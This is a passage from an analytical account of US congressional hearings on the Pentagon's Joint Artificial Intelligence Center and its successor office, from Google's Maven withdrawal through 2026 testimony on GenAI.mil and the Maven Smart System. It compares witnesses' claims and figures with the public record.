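He replied that Google had been one of many subcontractors on the contract, had completed its agreed work and had publicly withdrawn from any renewal. He said the decision rested on "entirely internal factors" and that it would be inappropriate for the Department to speculate about them.

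This was accurate but left out the main reason, which was already public. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, because they did not want it involved in war. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, the month of the hearing. Days later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. Shanahan came close to acknowledging this later in the same reply, when he wrote that employees of AI companies might have "different motivations and ethical concerns" about national security work.

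Brown said in his prepared statement that people often blamed cultural and ethical differences for the distance between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, but that "more often than not, the true deterrent is misaligned economics". A startup could run out of money before the Department awarded it a contract. As evidence that companies were willing to work with the Department, he reported that his unit had given contracts to 103 companies since June 2016, 43 of them new to defense work.

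Those numbers show that many companies would work with the military if it bought more quickly. They provide little evidence about companies that stayed away on principle, because those companies would not have bid. A count of companies is also not the best measure when a few large ones employ so much of the leading talent. When Peters asked Brown how to work with companies whose employees objected, Brown recommended open and frequent communication, which would do little to speed up contracts.

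The two explanations are more compatible than either man suggested. Shanahan pointed out that most AI companies got little of their business from the Department. A company like Google could easily give up a small defense contract when employees objected, but doing so would have been much more expensive for a startup that needed the revenue. Economics therefore helps explain when ethical objections prevail. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

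Shanahan told Peters that every company had an inherent right to decide "whether and how to work with DOD" on AI. A company can still refuse to sell to the Department, but it now has less room to set conditions once it has signed. NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and waivers can last no longer than a year. The memorandum is also meant to stop vendors from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval.

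### China's 2030 goal

Ernst opened the hearing by saying that China had released a strategy "last year", which would have been 2018, to take the lead in AI by 2030. Shaheen correctly dated the plan to 2017. According to a footnote in Brown's prepared statement, China's State Council issued it on 20 July 2017. Ernst correctly added that less than two months later, Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He said this on 1 September 2017. Her error about the year understated how long Beijing had already had to carry out its plan, which was 20 months.

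Shaheen asked what the American strategy was for staying ahead. Brown answered first and recommended federal research money, a push for science education like the one after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and a sense of national purpose. Asked whether the country was doing that, he replied, "You could always say we could be doing more." When she asked what more, he compared the two countries. China probably had more patents and more money going into startups, he said, while the United States was ahead in education, specialized computer chips and long-term research.

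The list was sensible, but Brown offered no figures for the comparison. His prepared statement reported a record $9.3 billion in venture funding for AI companies in 2018 but gave no Chinese total. Patent counts are also a rough guide because they do not show the quality of the inventions. Shaheen never got a list of specific new policies.

Brown was less careful in his opening remarks, telling the senators that, by law, every commercial AI innovation in China was "immediately transferred to the Chinese military". This overstated China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. The state can put heavy pressure on companies, but they do not automatically hand over every invention. The claim does not appear in Brown's prepared statement, which has footnotes for its main claims about China.

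Shaheen then said that the United States had not worked out how to respond to the theft of intellectual property. Shanahan agreed that everyone was concerned, and said that the government had taken the problem much more seriously in the past two years. He gave the example of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, whose products he said gave China a way in, but he presented no evidence for this in the open session. The example was also odd, because Shaheen had asked about theft and Shanahan was describing spying through purchased equipment. His comments on protecting the Center's own data, so that outsiders could not learn how it had built its algorithms, were more relevant. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted American sales to Huawei on national security grounds.

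Shanahan also worried about Chinese venture capital. If the Department did not give promising American companies an opportunity, he said, some of them would take money "from places like China". Brown had studied such investments for the Pentagon before joining his unit, and in his statement he listed them among China's ways of using American talent, along with research institutes, recruitment and academic partnerships. Neither man mentioned that the 2018 law containing Section 238 had also given the government wider powers to review foreign investments, including some minority stakes in companies with critical technology. Blocking Chinese investment would not give these companies another source of money, however, so Shanahan's argument for more Pentagon contracts still held.

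During the discussion of ethics, Peters had also warned that some adversaries might not accept the limits the United States placed on itself, and that American troops could face autonomous systems operating under completely different rules. Shanahan did not respond to this at the hearing. He later wrote to Heinrich that there was "no inherent contradiction" between using AI ethically and deterring war. That may be true in general, but he did not say what the Department would do if an enemy gained an advantage by removing human control.

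By 2026 one senator was more worried about the Pentagon loosening its own rules. A week after NSPM-11 ordered the new directive, Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American service members and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would reduce that danger if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

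## After March 2019: who answered to Congress for the Center

On 12 March 2019, Shanahan asked senators to wait two years before judging whether the Center was changing the Department. On 12 March 2021, House members discussed the Center at a hearing on national security and AI, but none of the witnesses worked there. The same was true of the House hearings in September 2020 and June 2021.

| Hearing | Witnesses | Connection with the Center |
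|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2020 | Eric Schmidt, Robert Work, Jose-Marie Griffiths, Mignon Clyburn | Members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress |
| 12 March 2021 | Schmidt, Work, Clyburn, Gilman Louie | Members of the same commission |
| 29 June 2021 | John Sherman | Acting chief information officer, whose office had previously overseen the Center |
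| 14 May 2026 | Cameron Stanley, Emil Michael, Owen West | Stanley led the Center's successor and reported to Michael |

No public testimony by Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who became director in October 2020, has been found. A web search for House hearings in 2021 returned none with him as a witness. This is weak evidence that he never testified, because the search did not cover Senate records or the committees' own hearing lists. It also does not show whether Shanahan or acting director Mulchandani testified between March 2019 and Groen's arrival. Any classified briefings would have left no public transcript.

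### Moving the Center up

In 2020 the Center still reported to the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The commission wanted it to report to the Secretary of Defense, who could delegate its oversight to the deputy secretary. In its defense bill, the House proposed putting the Center under the deputy secretary and giving it a board of advisers, but the Senate still had to agree.

At the September hearing, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former Pentagon official, complained that commissions kept making suggestions to a Department whose incentives got in the way of new technology (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). She asked what structural change would really help. Work, the commission's vice chairman, proposed that the chief information officer handle the cloud, data and other infrastructure, while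 the Center would concentrate on applications and answer to the top of the Department. A steering group of senior defense and intelligence officials would decide how to combine AI with other new technologies.

Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania pointed out that the Secretary could have moved the Center without a new law, and asked why he hadn't. Work replied that Deasy was very capable, the Center was "starting to hit its stride", and the Department was happy with its progress. He said the change should come "over time", then called the change the fastest way to transform the Department. Houlahan noticed the contradiction and asked for a timetable, and Work answered, "The sooner you do this, the better."

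Schmidt, the commission's chairman and a former Google chief executive, added that some people had not wanted the Center two or three years earlier, and that the Secretary had forced it through.

If the Center was doing well under Deasy, the argument for moving it depended on a prediction that the services would cooperate more with an office the deputy secretary supervised. That prediction is plausible, but reporting to the deputy secretary would not give the Center the control over the services' budgets and personnel that RAND had suggested.

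The final defense act for fiscal year 2021, which took effect in January 2021, moved the Center under the deputy secretary and provided for the board of advisers. It also let the director directly award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. Congress did not give the Center power over the services' budgets.

Congress strengthened the Center's position on purchasing and coordination less than two years after Shanahan told senators that he had the authority he needed. The new law suggests that his answer did not predict well what the Center would need, though he may have been right about his first few months.

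At the March 2021 hearing, Work said the Department should name the Center its "AI accelerant" (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). The Center would get as many applications as possible into use and offer the services expertise and shared tools, but leave basic research to others. He did not want it to become a central clearinghouse for every AI project. This was close to the role Deasy had described in 2018, except that the Center would have a more powerful supervisor.

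Schmidt still wanted AI to have "a higher reporting level" and more resources. If he meant the Center, the only higher level left was the Secretary. Elise Stefanik, now the ranking member, urged her colleagues to keep supporting the Center while letting the services and combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) develop their own systems.

### Data and people

In September 2020 Stefanik had also asked how the Department could make more of its data available for AI. Work answered with a story from the start of Project Maven, when he was deputy secretary. Shanahan had told him that the project could not go ahead because all the data for training its algorithms was classified secret. Work asked what would happen if they declassified it, and found that doing so was easy and gave away no secrets.

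He concluded that the Center and the Department's chief data officer should have the authority to declassify data for AI projects. That would have saved time, but one harmless case involving drone video is weak evidence that other kinds of data would be safe to release, and an office that needs data to finish its projects is not the most neutral judge of the risk.

The commissioners spoke most about staffing. They had worked with the Center and the Defense Innovation Board on a model of the workforce the government needed, with three technical roles and four non-technical ones. Griffiths, who led this work, told Lori Trahan of Massachusetts that the government could not tell which of its employees had AI skills. The military did not even know who could write code. Shanahan had relied on the special pay system for cyber staff, but Griffiths wanted to separate AI jobs from cyber jobs because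 the two had different missions and required different training.

Schmidt thought pay was less of a problem than Shanahan did. He said that in his four years leading the Defense Innovation Board, he had met many people who were willing to serve for low salaries but were driven mad by three-month waits for a job offer and email systems that barely worked. But he was mostly describing people who had already chosen to work with the Department, and those who had turned it down over money would have been harder for him to meet.

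Some evidence suggests that the cyber system shortened the wait for job offers. In a written answer to Houlahan in 2021, Sherman reported that U.S. Cyber Command took an average of 111 days to make a tentative offer before the system, and fewer than 60 days after it but before the pandemic. Those figures exclude the time needed for security clearances.

Clyburn told the March 2021 hearing that service members could not make a career of digital work, and called this "arguably, the single most important issue impeding modernization". Many of the experts the commission had interviewed at the start had since left the government because they could not keep working on AI. Shanahan had favored technical career tracks in 2019 but left them to the services. Clyburn thought the Department was unlikely to build the expertise quickly enough on its own and asked Congress to act.

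### Larsen's question about training

Congress had ordered the Department to write a strategy for teaching its workforce about AI, and the Center was responsible for it. The Department released the strategy three days before the September 2020 hearing, where Rick Larsen of Washington asked whether the commission had evaluated it. "The short answer is yes, sir," Clyburn replied, then described the commission's own recommendations.

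In March 2021 he asked whether the commission had looked at what the Center was doing. Clyburn again said yes and passed the question to Work, who talked about teaching computational thinking in schools and testing recruits for it. Neither witness gave an opinion of the Center's program.

Larsen tried a third time in June, when Sherman was the only witness (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Information Technology, Cybersecurity, and Information Assurance*, 2021). Sherman said that the Center "no longer reports to me directly" and that he would defer to Groen. He later answered in writing that the Center had started four pilot courses since October 2020, for senior leaders, product managers, purchasing staff and data scientists. One had finished and three were still running. The Center was evaluating them, but Sherman did not say how many people had enrolled or what they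 had learned.

It therefore took Larsen three hearings and more than nine months to get a few basic facts that anyone running the program could have given him right away. This was partly because of the new reporting line. It brought the Center closer to the top of the Department, but as a result the official who testified about the Department's technology no longer felt able to speak for the Center. The subcommittee could have solved this by calling Groen to testify.

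Larsen also asked whether the Department would be "AI-ready" by 2025, the commission's term for having the foundations for widespread AI use in place. Sherman said yes, but added that the Department still had an "urgent and unmet need" for a cloud service reaching from headquarters to the front line. Shanahan had warned about the same gap in 2019. A week after Sherman's testimony, the Department canceled the contract meant to fill it. Sherman was more encouraging about a new plan to send teams of data and AI specialists to the combatant commands.

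James Langevin, who now chaired the subcommittee, criticized the Department's budget documents. Its summary of spending on information technology and cyberspace had shrunk from 30 pages to six, and he thought only two of those had any substance. Another section was almost a copy of the 2020 version. If the Department were a high school student, he told Sherman, "I would have called this plagiarism." Sherman said a restriction on releasing some information might partly explain the shorter document. He took responsibility for the copying and promised to do better.

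Langevin was complaining about the whole technology budget, of which the Center was a small part, but Shanahan had promised Heinrich that AI spending would start to appear in that budget. Langevin also found that the Navy and Air Force classified the same security tools differently, which made the total nearly impossible to work out. The subcommittee then moved into a classified session, so any questions its members asked there about the Center are not in the public record.

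### What Groen told the press

Groen's views survive in press reports of remarks he made outside Congress. At a Pentagon briefing on 24 November 2020, he said he wanted to balance selected investments in new AI for combat with making sure every part of the Department could use the latest advances, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's New Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Details His Priorities* (2020).

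The following March, Groen said the Department needed to move faster on cloud services, common data standards and the use of AI in operations to keep its edge over China (Edwards, 2021, *Lt. Gen. Michael Groen*). That month, Mike Rogers of Alabama asked Schmidt about the size of the U.S. lead. Schmidt replied that the United States was "a little bit ahead" overall but could lose its lead within a few years. He thought China was already doing better in electronic commerce, financial transactions and surveillance. He did not assess military AI separately, which Groen would have been well placed to do.

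### The merger and the successor's testimony

In February 2022 the Department began merging the Center with its chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office's interim head was Sherman, who had told Larsen seven months earlier that he could not speak for the Center. The office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under research and engineering. That move undid much of what Work had argued for in 2020.

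Stanley, who by then led the office, testified to the House subcommittee on 14 May 2026 alongside Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit. Rich McCormick of Georgia asked him whether the move had helped or hindered the office. "It's definitely enhancing," Stanley replied, according to Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*. He said that he had never seen the office better connected and that he could reach his counterparts at DARPA or West's unit with one phone call. He may be right, but the presence of Michael, his new boss, may have influenced his answer.

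The move also changed who had to answer for the office's contracts. Ro Khanna of California asked Michael about the stock he had owned in xAI, an AI company with a $200 million contract from Stanley's office. Michael said that the contract was signed before the office came under him, and that he had then recused himself from all decisions about the company until he sold the stock. Khanna said he was satisfied.

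Stanley and Michael gave many figures on adoption. Michael said that GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for commercial AI models, had gained 1.4 million users in five months, out of about three million people with access. Only 80,000 people in the Department had used AI before. This is a large increase, but the number of users doesn't measure how much they use the platform. Michael's total of 69 million prompts works out to about ten per user per month.

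Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, gave some different figures:

| Measure | Written statement | Spoken testimony |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil users | More than 1.2 million | 1.4 million |
| AI agents built on the platform | More than 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Fastest contract award | 45 days | Six days |
| Chinese investment in computing and energy for AI | $150 billion to $300 billion | $300 billion |

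The first two differences probably reflect growth after Stanley's staff wrote the statement. The last two are harder to explain, and no member asked about them.

In the written statement, Stanley also said that the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that grew out of Project Maven, had more than 50,000 users. Stanley said the system had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Stanley wrote in one place that targeting times had fallen from days to seconds, and in another that they had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures may refer to different steps in the process, but Stanley did not identify the steps.

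Stanley said much less about staff. McCormick had asked how the move affected the office's people as well as its authority, but Stanley did not say how many worked there or whether the number had changed. In his statement, he reported that more than 30,000 people had been trained through GenAI.mil, about 2.5 percent of its reported users. Others may have learned elsewhere, but that is a small share for a Department whose training plans Larsen had been asking about since 2020.

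Stanley cited figures but set no targets by which Congress could later judge the office. Shanahan's benchmarks in 2019 had deadlines but no numbers. Stanley's figures mostly measured use and speed. None showed how often the Maven Smart System misidentified or missed a target, the kind of measure Lisa Porter had asked for in 2018.

Sara Jacobs of California came closest to asking about this. She pointed out that the Department's directive on autonomous weapons did not cover systems like Maven, which help find and classify possible targets before a person decides whether to strike. She asked why the Department had no equivalent policy for AI in those earlier decisions. Stanley replied that the Department's rules on lethal force were older than its use of AI and already robust, and that it viewed AI like "any other technology". He referred questions about individual policies to other officials.

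Jacobs asked Stanley whether his office considered the risk to civilians when choosing AI tools, and he answered, "Every day, Congresswoman." He argued that people and AI both make mistakes on their own and make better decisions together. The Department could test this claim by comparing error rates with and without the software, but Stanley offered no such comparison. Jacobs also asked Michael whether the Department planned to change the directive. Michael, speaking three weeks before the presidential order to update it, said he was not involved in any change but would not promise that there would never be one.
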